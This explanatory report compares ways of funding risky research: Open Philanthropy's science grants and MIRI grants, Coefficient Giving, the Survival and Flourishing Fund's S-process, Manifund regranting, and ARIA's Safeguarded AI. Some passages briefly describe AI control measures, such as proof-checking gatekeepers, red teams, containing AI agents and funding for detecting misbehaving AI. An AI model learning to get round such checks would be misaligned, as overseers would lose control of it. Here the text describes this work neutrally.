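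Open Philanthropy's science team read every abstract, then spent three to four hours on each evaluation of the 73 proposals that remained. After consulting outside experts on some of them, Open Philanthropy funded four, for a total of $10.8 million:

| University | Grant | Project | Main reason it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona State | $6.4 million | Test a vaccine to prevent many kinds of cancer in 800 pet dogs | The idea was new, and such trials are rare and difficult |
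| Notre Dame | $2.1 million | Read the sequence of single protein molecules | Measurements at this scale are hard to make reliably |
| Rockefeller | $1.5 million | Study how yellow fever virus exploits the machinery that controls its host's genes | Scientists had only recently discovered the mechanism |
| California, San Francisco | $825,000 | Repair damaged livers with stem cells | Surgeons would have to remove damaged cells without destroying the liver's structure |

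The program partly supported the idea that good risky research goes unfunded. Open Philanthropy found four projects worth funding, and its staff believed they had passed over others that deserved funding. But they were surprised that many of the proposals were rather conventional for a program that asks for research capable of transforming a field. Youngs suspected that applicants were proposing less ambitious work to get past review panels.

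If so, a funder who tolerates failure can't influence what scientists propose by stepping in after they have written their proposals. Open Philanthropy might have received bolder ideas if it had announced its own competition and built a reputation for funding them. It may also be that most of these scientists had no bolder ideas, in which case more money for risky research would not have helped much.

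The two funders' reviewers also disagreed. Coefficient Giving's *Scientific Research Grants from the 2016 NIH Transformative Research Award RFP* shows that 44% of the proposals that passed Open Philanthropy's first stage had also advanced to the second phase of NIH's review, compared with 40% of Open Philanthropy's final 15. If the reviewers had similar tastes, the share should have risen as Open Philanthropy eliminated weaker proposals.

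This may be because Open Philanthropy was looking for the greatest benefit to humanity, while NIH was looking for ideas that could overturn scientific thinking. The two agreed more about the very best proposals. Open Philanthropy's reviewers gave the abstracts of NIH's 12 winners an average score of 3.6 out of 5, high enough for all of them to pass the first stage, though a quarter of them got a low score from at least one reviewer.

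Nine years after Open Philanthropy announced the grants, the outcome of the largest is still unclear. Calviri (2024), which developed the dog vaccine, announced that the trial had ended in May 2024 with no significant side effects. The company was still analyzing whether vaccinated dogs got less cancer. Its chief executive, Stephen Johnston, called the early results encouraging and said the company had begun producing an improved version to sell. Calviri does not appear to have published the main result since.

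The company has since begun testing a vaccine as a treatment for dogs that already have hemangiosarcoma, a cancer of the blood vessels. *Legacy fuels UWVC leadership in comprehensive cancer care* (Ginder-Vogel) reports that the trial had enrolled 54 of a planned 60 dogs by early 2026 and that researchers expected to analyze the results in the fall. Because every dog already has cancer and also receives standard treatment, this trial cannot show whether the original vaccine prevents the disease.

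The larger trial may not give a clear answer either. Open Philanthropy knew when it made the grant that even 800 dogs might be too few. If a quarter of the 400 dogs on a placebo developed cancer during the trial, and the vaccine reduced that rate by a fifth, the trial would have only about a 40% chance of detecting the effect. A disappointing result could therefore mean that the idea was wrong or that the study was too small, and a funder learns much less from the second kind of failure.

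The four grants are also weak evidence about Open Philanthropy's ability to find hits. If each had a 10% chance of success, all four would fail 66% of the time.

### Claimed hits and a more cautious approach

Coefficient Giving now describes a less extreme portfolio than the one Karnofsky imagined. It expects some grants to achieve nothing, many to do about as well as planned, and a few to provide much of the total benefit. It also suspects that its estimates are more often optimistic than pessimistic, and sees this as a practical reason to prefer safer grants when the value of a risky one is very uncertain.

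Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, has also changed his position. He used to think that the best grants would be either very safe or very risky. Safe grants offered quick feedback that a funder could learn from, and the possible gains from very risky ones could make up for the lack of quick feedback. Grants in the middle seemed to have neither advantage. Berger now says in Stanford Social Innovation Review that excellent grants can fall anywhere in this range, and cites policy advocacy and global health research as examples from the middle.

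Coefficient Giving's strongest evidence for its approach is a list of successes. In 2017 it began supporting David Baker's laboratory, which was trying to design proteins with then-unproven machine-learning methods. Baker shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. The funder also supported campaigns against cages for hens, which it says have improved the lives of more than 250 million birds a year.

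Open Philanthropy's early support for the movement to allow more housing in American cities is a clearer example of what a small grant can do. In 2015 Brian Hanlon was a Forest Service employee who campaigned for new housing as a volunteer. A grant let him work on it full-time, and he went on to found California YIMBY, which helped pass a 2025 state law allowing apartment buildings near frequent public transit. Many other people worked for that law, but the grant's first effect, letting Hanlon campaign full-time, is easy to trace.

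Coefficient Giving also acknowledges disappointments. Its grants for gene drives, a technology that could eliminate malaria-carrying mosquitoes, have advanced the science but not yet saved lives. Governments never authorized most of the pandemic-preparedness funding that its grantees sought after Covid-19. Many of its science projects finished without advancing their fields much.

Publishing these failures makes the account more credible, but Coefficient Giving does not say how many risky grants it made or their total cost. Without those figures, nobody can calculate its success rate or compare the hits with what the same money would have achieved through proven charities. Successes would be most convincing if staff had identified them in advance as possible hits and estimated their chances.

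Berger's largest regrets include waiting too long to enter neglected fields such as lead poisoning. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger reports that the organization directed more than $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than the foundation of Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Berger wants to keep making grants that look strange, but expects growth and outside donors to push the organization toward safer ones. New donors may also ask for the kind of written justification that Karnofsky thought would steer staff away from unusual ideas.

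## Private alignment funders: individual judgment, regranting and new organizations

In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research nonprofit founded in 2000, even though it had reviewed the group's work and found it unimpressive. Private funders of alignment research still let one or two people's enthusiasm outweigh other people's doubts, but they now make much larger grants, decide more quickly and help start new organizations.

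### Funding MIRI despite the reviews

MIRI was then working mainly on "agent foundations", a set of mathematical problems about how a very capable AI system could reason reliably. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five recent results, which four technical advisers and eight outside academics helped review. Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, and that its problems probably mattered less than others Open Philanthropy could fund. It thought a bright graduate student without a supervisor might have produced as much in one to three years.

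It funded MIRI anyway, largely because its own judgment might be wrong. Few people were qualified to judge the work, and Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic. MIRI also attracted researchers to a tiny field and approached it in an unusual way. If its ideas proved valuable, traditional funders probably would not have paid for them.

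Open Philanthropy felt it could defend giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose an amount that would signal moderate support. It also saw a risk of harm, because it believed MIRI's undiplomatic style had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or reluctant to work on it.

Open Philanthropy had planned to look at MIRI more closely after two years, but it increased its support in 2017. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), it explained that a highly regarded machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it skeptical, but it now saw a stronger case that the research might be extremely valuable. ARPA-E's managers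 seem to choose projects similarly, giving weight to a proposal's most enthusiastic reviewer.

A committee combined its members' judgments to set the size of the 2019 grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019). Open Philanthropy used the same method in 2020.

| Year | Grant to MIRI | Main basis for the amount |
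|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | A long review that left strong reservations |
| 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | One very positive outside review |
| 2019 | $2.65 million over two years | A committee's combined judgments |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | A committee's combined judgments |

These grants add up to $14.6 million. In 2020 MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, said that the research directions it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed" (MIRI 2020). By 2024 MIRI had made policy and communications its top focus. Because the grants were for general support, MIRI could drop a failing line of research and keep its funding. This is how tolerance of honest negative results is supposed to work, but it also meant Open Philanthropy paid for research quite different from the work it had reviewed.

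### A billion dollars a year

Coefficient Giving, as the funder is now called, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). These totals include work outside alignment research.

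A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. This achieves much of the delegation that Karnofsky hoped for in 2016.

The fastest decision Coefficient Giving describes was on a $10 million grant to help Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. The grant was 20 times the size of its first grant to MIRI, which went through a far more elaborate review. Tsimerman's mathematical record is easy to check in 12 days, but it is much harder to tell in that time whether other leading mathematicians will want to work on AI safety or be good at it.

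Grantees that Coefficient Giving already trusts can get large sums for several years. Its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to detect and control misbehaving AI systems. They also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. That is almost $23 million a year, up from less than $8.5 million a year over the previous four years. Two or three years is short compared with an HHMI appointment, but it means a team doesn't have to justify every setback within a few months.

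Much of this approach, including the small number of decision-makers and the willingness to make large bets on trusted people, comes from hits-based giving. The sense of a deadline is newer. Coefficient Giving's head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking thinks transformative AI could arrive within a few years, and expects a wave of new donors. Coefficient Giving wants organizations to start growing now because they need time to hire and plan before they can use that money well.

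### Resolution and its portfolio of theories

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute. The other founders come from that institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group that uses pure mathematics to study how neural networks learn.

Developers can observe how an AI system behaves in training and tests, but not everything it will do on long, complicated tasks in the world. Resolution argues that AI companies mostly react to alignment problems as they appear, and so gain little insight into when their methods will fail. It wants to find principled reasons to expect good behavior in tests to carry over to situations developers can't control.

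A better scientific theory of deep learning could help, for example by showing when in training an intervention has the most effect. Resolution is also looking for mathematical guarantees that a training method makes unsafe behavior acceptably rare, provided developers use enough data and training time. The founders hope to prove this under simplifying assumptions, rather than for neural networks themselves, and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible.

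Game theory and learning theory could complement each other in research on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can assess their claims. Game theory might show that debate is safe once both systems have found their best strategies. That result is of little use if practical training never leads them to those strategies, and learning theory could help show whether it does.

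The founders do not know of any approach that is highly likely to succeed on its own, so they plan to pursue many at once. They aim to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and to give research directors substantial freedom over their own areas. They also plan to spend heavily on AI agents that can do mathematics and run experiments.

Like an FRO, Resolution is a nonprofit with a full-time team, fills a gap that its founders see between AI companies and smaller research groups, and will publish most of its work openly. But it is pursuing a collection of research bets rather than building one tool and then closing, and its founders want to be ready to raise at least ten times their initial target if the early work goes well. The grant is also almost five times what the average FRO receives.

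Results will also be harder to judge. The funder of a microscope project can check whether the microscope works, but Coefficient Giving may have to decide whether a theory of alignment has become more convincing, the kind of question it had so much trouble answering about MIRI.

The bets could also fail together, like grants that all rest on one theory, because AI agents are meant to speed up all of them. Five independent bets with a 10% chance each would have about a 41% chance of producing at least one success. Now suppose that none can succeed in time without automated research, which has a 50% chance of working, and that each bet has a 20% chance if it does. Each still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to

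0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁵) ≈ 34%

The founders say that automation may not work in time. They argue that keeping the bets together will help because teams can warn each other about obstacles or use partial results to fill gaps in each other's work. In this example, sharing would have to raise each bet's chance of success, given that automation works, from 20% to about 29% to make up for their shared dependence on automation.

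### Looking for founders

Coefficient Giving also funds people who do not yet have an organization. Project Tailwind, its call for founders of new AI safety initiatives, uses talent scouts, pays a bounty for successful referrals, and holds pitch days and workshops with partners. Coefficient Giving wants "philanthropic founders" who would build institutions that markets won't provide, and it thinks many suitable people now work at leading AI companies.

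Tailwind's staff can shape an idea before anyone has written it down, whereas Open Philanthropy saw the rejected NIH applications too late to influence them. But Tailwind's staff can also persuade people to pursue ideas that appeal mainly to the funder, so a founder's willingness to take the money is weak evidence that the idea is good.

The funder also uses a more conventional tool, the request for proposals, and issued one for technical AI safety research in 2025. It publishes a description of the research it wants, and anyone can respond. Staff usually prepare a request by reviewing the literature and consulting many outside experts, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which advertises fellowships with the team. Staff still choose the topics, but an open request can reach researchers they have never met, whereas Tailwind's scouts and referrals depend more on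 personal networks.

### How the S-process turns opinions into grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organizes grants for the investor Jaan Tallinn, relies on the judgment of several "recommenders", who do not have to agree. It calls this method the "S-process", where S stands for simulation.

Each recommender estimates how valuable the first dollar to an applicant would be and how quickly the value falls as the applicant gets more. Recommenders discuss the applications and revise their estimates during the round. Tallinn specifies in a similar way how much to defer to each recommender. Software then simulates each recommender spending a share of the money, always on what they value most at that point.

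For example, suppose Ana can direct $300,000 and Ben $100,000. They are considering a theory group and a testing group:

| | Value of the first dollar to Ana | Value of the first dollar to Ben | Amount at which more money becomes worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory group | 10 | 0 | $500,000 |
| Testing group | 6 | 6 | $300,000 |

If the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line, Ana alone would give $250,000 to the theory group and $50,000 to the testing group, where the next dollar to either would be worth 5. But Ben gives all $100,000 to the testing group, which reduces the value of its next dollar to 4. Ana therefore gives her whole $300,000 to the theory group, which brings the value of its next dollar to 4 too.

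If the fund had averaged the two sets of values and divided the same $400,000, the theory group would have received only about $233,000. The S-process protects a proposal that one person loves and another thinks worthless, as long as the first person has money to direct.

The fund also includes a simulated recommender that uses the average of everyone's values. It accounted for about a tenth of the $34.33 million recommended in 2025, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). That round had 12 human recommenders in three tracks: a main one and two that focused on freedom and fairness. MIRI and FAR AI, another safety research group, got their money in very different ways:

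| Source of the recommendation | MIRI | FAR AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main track | $46,000 | $63,000 |
| Freedom track | $1,561,000 | $10,000 |
| Fairness track | $0 | $170,000 |
| Average of all recommenders | $0 | $676,000 |
| Total | $1,607,000 | $919,000 |

Nine years after Open Philanthropy's first grant, MIRI still depended on a few strong supporters. The main track contributed little, perhaps partly because of a conflict of interest, since Soares was one of its recommenders. Most of MIRI's total was a matching pledge, which it could collect only if other donors gave too.

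Tallinn's decisions about whom to trust had a large effect. The fund had expected the three recommenders in the freedom track to direct $2 million to $4 million, but they directed almost $14 million, about 41% of the total. The method divides the work of evaluating applicants among many people, but Tallinn still controls how much each opinion counts.

Once recommenders have entered their values, the fund can use those values to advise other donors. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) simulates how the round would have distributed more money. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, would have received $220,000 of an extra $5 million and $1.21 million of an extra $15 million.

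Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in 2026, lets other donors use the S-process directly. Its first round was expected to involve about $20 million, according to *Introducing Lightcone Commons* by Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the evaluators. Donors can choose whose evaluations to follow. When several want to fund the same project, the platform splits the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away, so they have less reason to wait for each other to pay first. For a $100,000 grant, a donor giving away $1 million would pay $25,000 and a donor giving away $3 million would pay $75,000.

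### Speculation grants

An S-process round takes six to eight months. For applicants who cannot wait that long, the Survival and Flourishing Fund has about 40 "speculators", each of whom can approve a grant alone, sometimes within a week. Their budgets average about $500,000, according to the fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*.

Speculators also decide most of what recommenders see, since more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had already received a speculation grant (Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*). An applicant who cannot persuade any of the 40 speculators therefore has little chance in the main round.

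In the next round, the recommenders assess each speculation grant, and the fund adjusts the speculator's budget. In the fund's own example, a speculator called Alice has $200,000 and recommends a $50,000 grant. The recommenders judge that it did as much good as $33,000 would have done at the value of the round's best dollar. Tallinn has set aside enough to credit speculators with three times the value of their grants, so Alice's new budget is

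$200,000 − $50,000 + (3 × $33,000) = $249,000

At that rate, a speculator breaks even if a grant is a third as valuable as the best use of the money. The applicant keeps the grant even if the recommenders dislike it. In 2025, speculators gave some organizations a total of $590,000 more than was later recommended for them in the round.

A commenter on Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source* worried that this system could reward risky grants that do more harm than good. Suppose a $50,000 grant has a 40% chance of looking as good as the round's best use and a 60% chance of looking harmful. If recommenders cannot score it below zero, Alice can expect to get back

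0.4 × 3 × $50,000 = $60,000

That is more than the grant cost, no matter how much harm it might do. In practice, the next round usually comes too soon for anyone to know the result, so recommenders mostly have to judge the grant's prospects, and they can mark it down for possible harm.

This reduces the danger but creates another. A speculator's budget grows if the next group of recommenders agrees with the speculator, so the safest way to keep it is to guess what they will like. The fund also limits the credit for each dollar granted, so one extraordinary success cannot make up for a long run of failures, as it could in hits-based giving.

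### Manifund's regrantors

Manifund, a funding platform, has run an AI safety regranting program every year since 2023. In 2025, 13 "regrantors" gave away a total of $2 million. For a similar program in 2026, Manifund proposed giving 10 to 15 people $100,000 each initially, and more to those who make exciting grants. With $5 million, it would give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and try out 20 others with $50,000 each.

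Regrantors make their own decisions and can often get money to a project within days. They can also make small grants that would hardly be worth a large foundation's time. In October 2023, Joel Becker gave $7,200 to Rob Long, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious. The money let Long spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. Becker explained publicly that Long had projects almost ready to start and good contacts at AI companies, but was unsure whether to ask them for a desk and access to their models.

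Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, since most specialists know of a few opportunities that others have missed. Manifund also finds adding regrantors easier than hiring and managing permanent staff. It believes one early grant, to Timaeus, has already justified the cost of the whole program.

Letting any one person approve a grant makes it easier to fund both good unusual ideas and bad ones. Suppose all 13 regrantors look at a project, and each independently has a 5% chance of wanting to fund it. The chance that at least one does is

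1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 49%

This is valuable if the other 12 have overlooked a good idea, but dangerous if they have noticed that the project could do serious harm. Manifund publishes its grants, so other people can criticize a regrantor's choices, and speculators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund are expected to notify one another of their decisions, but neither arrangement gives the others a veto.

Many of Manifund's best regrantors have worked at AI companies. They know the research well, but they may also know the people asking for money. Manifund now wants such employees to fund part of their regranting budgets themselves, which would give them a personal reason to choose carefully.

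The four ways of awarding grants differ most in speed and in what happens after a grant:

| | Who has to say yes | Speed | What good judgment earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Usually the lead investigator and one other person | 12 days in one recent case | No set formula |
| S-process round | One recommender with enough money to direct | Six to eight months | More money to direct, if Tallinn agrees |
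| Speculation grant | One speculator | A week at the fastest | A larger budget, if later recommenders agree |
| Manifund | One regrantor | Often days | A larger budget, if Manifund agrees |

### How fast and how large

Much of the case for speed depends on how soon transformative AI will arrive. Suppose an organization has three years left for its work to matter. Three more months of investigation would leave it with 33 months instead of 36, so the extra checking would have to make the funded work about 9% more valuable on average to justify the delay. With ten years left, it would have to add less than 3%. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI program is uncertain about timelines and thinks most of the program's work would still be worth doing if they are long. The case for approving grants in days would be much weaker with long timelines.

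Faster decisions also let a small staff make more grants. But Wildeford worries that a hits-based funder with poor judgment could end up giving almost at random, and this concern is more serious when fewer people check each grant. Coefficient Giving may have spent several billion dollars before anyone can tell from the results who was right.

Irving and the other founders of Resolution argue for large organizations. If separate groups exchange ideas only every six months, they do so just six times in three years. One organization can also share the cost of the security that AI companies may demand before giving outsiders access to their best models. The founders expect raising money to be easier for one large organization than for many small ones.

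They recognize that this last advantage is partly a loss for other groups, because experienced researchers are scarce and Resolution will try to hire people who might otherwise start their own organizations. It does not currently plan to train early-career researchers who need substantial mentoring, and its founders worry that there will be fewer places for newcomers with new ideas.

Funding is also concentrated. Coefficient Giving committed about ten times as much in August 2026 as Tallinn's entire 2025 round was expected to distribute. An organization that needs $30 million a year and fails to persuade Coefficient Giving has few other potential funders. In 2018 Karnofsky was very hesitant to provide more than half of any organization's budget, but Coefficient Giving alone has since approved more for Resolution than the $100 million to $150 million its founders first set out to raise. New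 donors may not solve the problem if, as Chen suspects, much of their money depends on the same AI company valuations.

When so much money comes from one funder, researchers have good reason to work on whatever its staff find promising. Irving and the other founders believe that safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. They stayed independent partly to avoid this, but fear that urgent, practical work could crowd out theory at Resolution too. They say they may later make grants to smaller groups, and will recommend them to funders until then. Those groups could end up relying on a much larger rival for money or a recommendation.

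## Managed programs and support for individuals in alignment

Alignment funders have used ARPA-style programs and long-term support for individual researchers much less than hits-based giving and regranting. The clearest example of a managed program is Safeguarded AI, which Britain's ARIA launched in 2024 with £59 million. Within about two years, ARIA had cancelled an award worth almost a third of the program's budget, dropped the planned expansion of its applications and changed its director.

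### A gatekeeper for powerful AI

The program's first director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer who wanted mathematical proof that an AI system was safe to use. Developers usually rely on tests, which Dalrymple (2024) argues in *Safeguarded AI* can reveal problems but give little assurance about untested situations.

Dalrymple's alternative was a "gatekeeper", which would let an AI system operate only with a proof that it would stay within agreed limits. To have an AI system run a power grid, for example, engineers would first work with AI models to describe the grid mathematically and define what counts as harm. People would check this description line by line. Developers would then train a system to run the grid, and another AI model would search for a proof that the system met the definition of safety. A small, simple program would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust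 the AI that found it.

The definition of safety might set a limit such as

P(the system harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing) < 0.0001

The proof covers only what is in the mathematical description. If engineers forget that a storm can bring down two power lines at once, the system could pass the check and still cause a blackout.

Much alignment research has no goal that a manager can turn into milestones, but Dalrymple avoided this problem by narrowing the research question. Researchers can show that a particular controller meets a specified limit on a specified model of a grid, whereas it is hard to say when they have shown that an AI system has good intentions.

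The program had three parts, each meant to answer an objection. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for proposals for the machine-learning award, set out the schedule:

| Part | Objection it was meant to answer | Plan in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Nobody can define safety mathematically in the real world | A full specification of the language by September 2026 and working software a year later |
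| Machine learning | Training AI systems to meet such a definition would not be competitive | One £18 million award to a nonprofit, starting in early 2026 |
| Applications | Nobody would use the results | Two to four areas chosen by July 2026, with products or real pilots by the end of 2027 |

Dalrymple thought that success in any one part would be valuable, but the schedule made the parts depend on each other. The machine-learning nonprofit was supposed to approve the requirements for the software and later maintain it. The same kind of dependence had caused problems in DARPA's Strategic Computing program.

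### Cancelling the largest award

To find the machine-learning nonprofit, ARIA offered to pay up to five teams to write full proposals over three and a half months (ARIA (2025)). Other teams could apply too. Each full proposal was to be 30 to 50 pages long, with evidence that other funders had conditionally promised at least £3.6 million.

ARIA cancelled the competition before choosing a winner. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the leading AI models had improved faster than expected. A specialist team now seemed much less useful, because commercial progress would probably supply many of the capabilities it was meant to develop. Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, the program's technical specialist, that the competition would more likely than not end without a winner. The technology officer suggested stopping immediately,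 and ARIA's chief executive agreed.

The ARPA model let a manager who had designed a program around one large award abandon that award within months, rather than choose a team just because the money was in the budget. If Dalrymple was right about commercial progress, the award would have paid for something that was coming anyway.

But that reasoning covers only part of the award's purpose. ARIA also wanted a nonprofit with strong security and a board committed to the public interest, because Dalrymple expected the technology to make AI less prone to accidents but easier to misuse. AI companies may develop the same capabilities without those protections.

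*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, gives a second reason for the change. The original program was meant to help build international agreement that powerful AI should work only behind gatekeepers. Ammann now thinks timely agreement is less likely, so the program aims to make society more resilient instead. ARIA moved the £18 million to tooling.

ARIA also cancelled the second phase of applications in areas such as energy and supply chains. It had planned to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than giving everyone access to a general-purpose chat model. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan rested on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and rapid progress had disproved that hypothesis.

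The teams already working on applications could finish their first phase on schedule, and ARIA considered extensions for a few that had done exceptionally well. One first-phase team had interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains work. Letting such teams finish gave them some of the protection that, under Manso's model, a funder should offer when it ends a line of work. The teams that had applied for the machine-learning award lost their chance at it for reasons unrelated to the quality of their proposals, though ARIA had paid some of them for their time.

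### A new director and eight-week sprints

ARIA's program directors usually serve three years, with a possible two-year extension. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) describes how Dalrymple stepped down after almost three years to become a technical adviser and Ammann took over. With fixed terms, a successor may lose interest in the program, but Ammann had helped run this one since before its launch.

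Under Ammann, the applications part focuses on cybersecurity. ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, previously led HACMS, a DARPA program that used mathematical proof to protect vehicle software, including a helicopter's, against hackers.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, sought three to six "Blue Teams" to build software and prove that it has certain security properties. Each would get roughly £2.5 million to £3.5 million. A separate "Red Team" would try to break what they built. The work runs in eight-week cycles:

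| Weeks | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1–6 | Blue Teams build a component and prove its security properties |
| 7 | The Red Team attacks it and reports the results |
| 8 | Blue Teams review the report and agree on their next target with ARIA |

This schedule would be unworkable without AI. Proving the correctness of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with 9,300 lines of code, took about 27 person-years. At that rate, a team of three would verify about 1,300 lines in 15 months. ARIA expects AI to greatly speed up the search for proofs, and lets teams choose harder targets as AI improves. The program has a Red Team partly because a flawless proof can still leave out a real method of attack.

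By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, at least one more than it had planned. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Work was due to begin in September, leaving time for only one full cycle by early December, so it is too soon to judge the results. ARIA still invites proposals on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, but says it may fund none in a given round.

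### How closely Safeguarded AI follows the ARPA model

ARIA's Safeguarded AI program reflects one manager's vision. Outside experts review proposals, but the program director leads the selection and considers how the projects fit together. ARIA expects proposals to be outstanding in some respects and weaker in others, which should help ideas that averaging scores tends to eliminate.

Competition between teams is much weaker than in BEEST, ARPA-E's battery program, where ten teams built competing designs. For the machine-learning award, teams competed only with plans, and just one would have received the money to carry its plan out. The Blue Teams work on different targets, so if one fails to secure a piece of critical software, another team's success will not make up for the failure.

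The theory projects are more varied. ARIA had expected to make 10 to 16 awards, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI*, but it funded 22. The researchers use different kinds of mathematics, but ARIA wants them to produce a single definition of the program's languages. Dalrymple planned to judge the researchers largely by how much they built on one another's work, with some subjective review, and was willing to change the problems they worked on every few months or even monthly. He had not found a target as clear as BEEST's cost per kilowatt-hour, at least for the theory.

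ARIA has shown that it will cancel large parts of a program, but those parts, a machine-learning award and a second phase of applications, had not started. It is harder to stop a team that has hired people and is missing its goals. On its *Safeguarded AI* page about the tooling work, ARIA marks seven of the 22 theory projects as "closed" without explaining whether they finished on schedule or were ended early. If some failed, knowing why would help other researchers.

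The changes also make the program harder to evaluate. ARIA has kept the original plan online beside the new one, so outsiders can at least see that the program no longer aims to have products or pilots in several physical industries by the end of 2027. A successful cybersecurity demonstration would show that AI can help people produce secure software, but not that a gatekeeper can let a powerful AI system run a power grid more safely and efficiently than today's methods do.

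Safeguarded AI is now also less directly about alignment. Its software may help people contain AI agents or check their work, but Ammann lists as an open question whether the leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. How useful AI can be to the program depends partly on other people's alignment research.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, has spread its money across many more researchers. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund backed by a coalition that included Canada's AI safety institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and ARIA. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, and OpenAI's contribution of about £5.6 million helped bring the total to more than £27 million.

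The institute announced its first 60 projects, from eight countries, at the same time. An equal split of £27 million would give each project £450,000. The fund offered grants of up to £1 million and access to computing power. It invited work from fields as different as complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and machine learning.

The Alignment Project is closer to a conventional call for proposals than to an ARPA-style program. The institute published a list of research problems, applicants proposed their own projects, and experts helped assess them. The 60 projects share a subject but do not compete to reach one technical target, and no single manager moves money among them as results arrive.

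Supporting individuals may suit a field where nobody knows which approach will work. A mathematician can spend two years working on a theorem, even though it would look like a missed milestone in an eight-week sprint. But this also leaves a fund less able to shift money toward an approach that suddenly looks promising.

Pooling the money also gives the research some independence from the AI companies that help fund it. OpenAI said that its contribution would let the fund support more projects that had already passed review, without changing how the institute chose them. A researcher whose results embarrass one company is safer if that company supplies only a fraction of the fund and does not choose which projects receive grants. However, Irving and other alignment researchers have since left the institute for Resolution, taking with them some of the expertise that a fund like this needs.

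### Fellowships and grants to independent researchers

Alignment has no close equivalent of an HHMI appointment. The main forms of support for individuals are shorter, smaller or aimed at people at a different stage of their careers:

| | Usual length | Money | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHMI appointment | Seven years | About $11 million each for the 2024 group | A review, then seven more years or a two-year phase-out |
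| Open Phil AI Fellowship | Up to five years of a PhD | $40,000 a year to live on, $10,000 a year for expenses, and tuition | Support ends |
| AI2050 fellowship | Two or three years | Hundreds of thousands of dollars for early-career researchers, and more for senior ones | Support ends |
| Long-Term Future Fund grant | A year or less, often six months | Often tens of thousands of dollars | The researcher can apply again |

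The Open Phil AI Fellowship was the closest to HHMI in length. Open Philanthropy chose its first fellows in 2018 and its last known class in 2022. Fellows did not have to complete a fixed project, so a student whose first idea failed could try another without losing funding, but they still needed publications to get their next job.

Schmidt Sciences' AI2050 program, which began in 2022 with a commitment of $125 million over five years, supports both established academics and early-career researchers. It covers a broad set of problems that people must solve for AI to benefit society by 2050, including alignment. The program selects fellows as individuals, but they also propose specific research, so it combines features of a fellowship and a project grant.

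The Long-Term Future Fund often funds people without a university post or an employer, whom these fellowships would probably miss. It is part of EA Funds, which grew out of the effective altruism movement. One fund manager investigates each application, and several then vote on it. A typical grant might let a software engineer spend six months learning to do alignment research, or let an independent researcher finish a paper.

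Such a grant tolerates failure in the sense that the fund can afford to lose $40,000 on someone with no track record. But it includes nothing like HHMI's two-year phase-out, so a researcher whose next application fails may have no salary the following month.

### Long commitments and short timelines

People who expect transformative AI within a few years see little use in a seven-year award. If such AI arrives in three years, the last four years of research may come too late to influence how developers build it. The research may also become obsolete long before then. ARIA invited proposals for a two-year machine-learning program in June 2025 and had abandoned the idea by the end of November.

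Suppose that after each year there is a 20% chance that progress in AI has made a researcher's work pointless. The expected number of useful years in a seven-year award is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁶ ≈ 4.0

A two-year award would provide 1.8 useful years on average, so the funder could expect 90% of it to pay for useful work, compared with about 56% of the long award.

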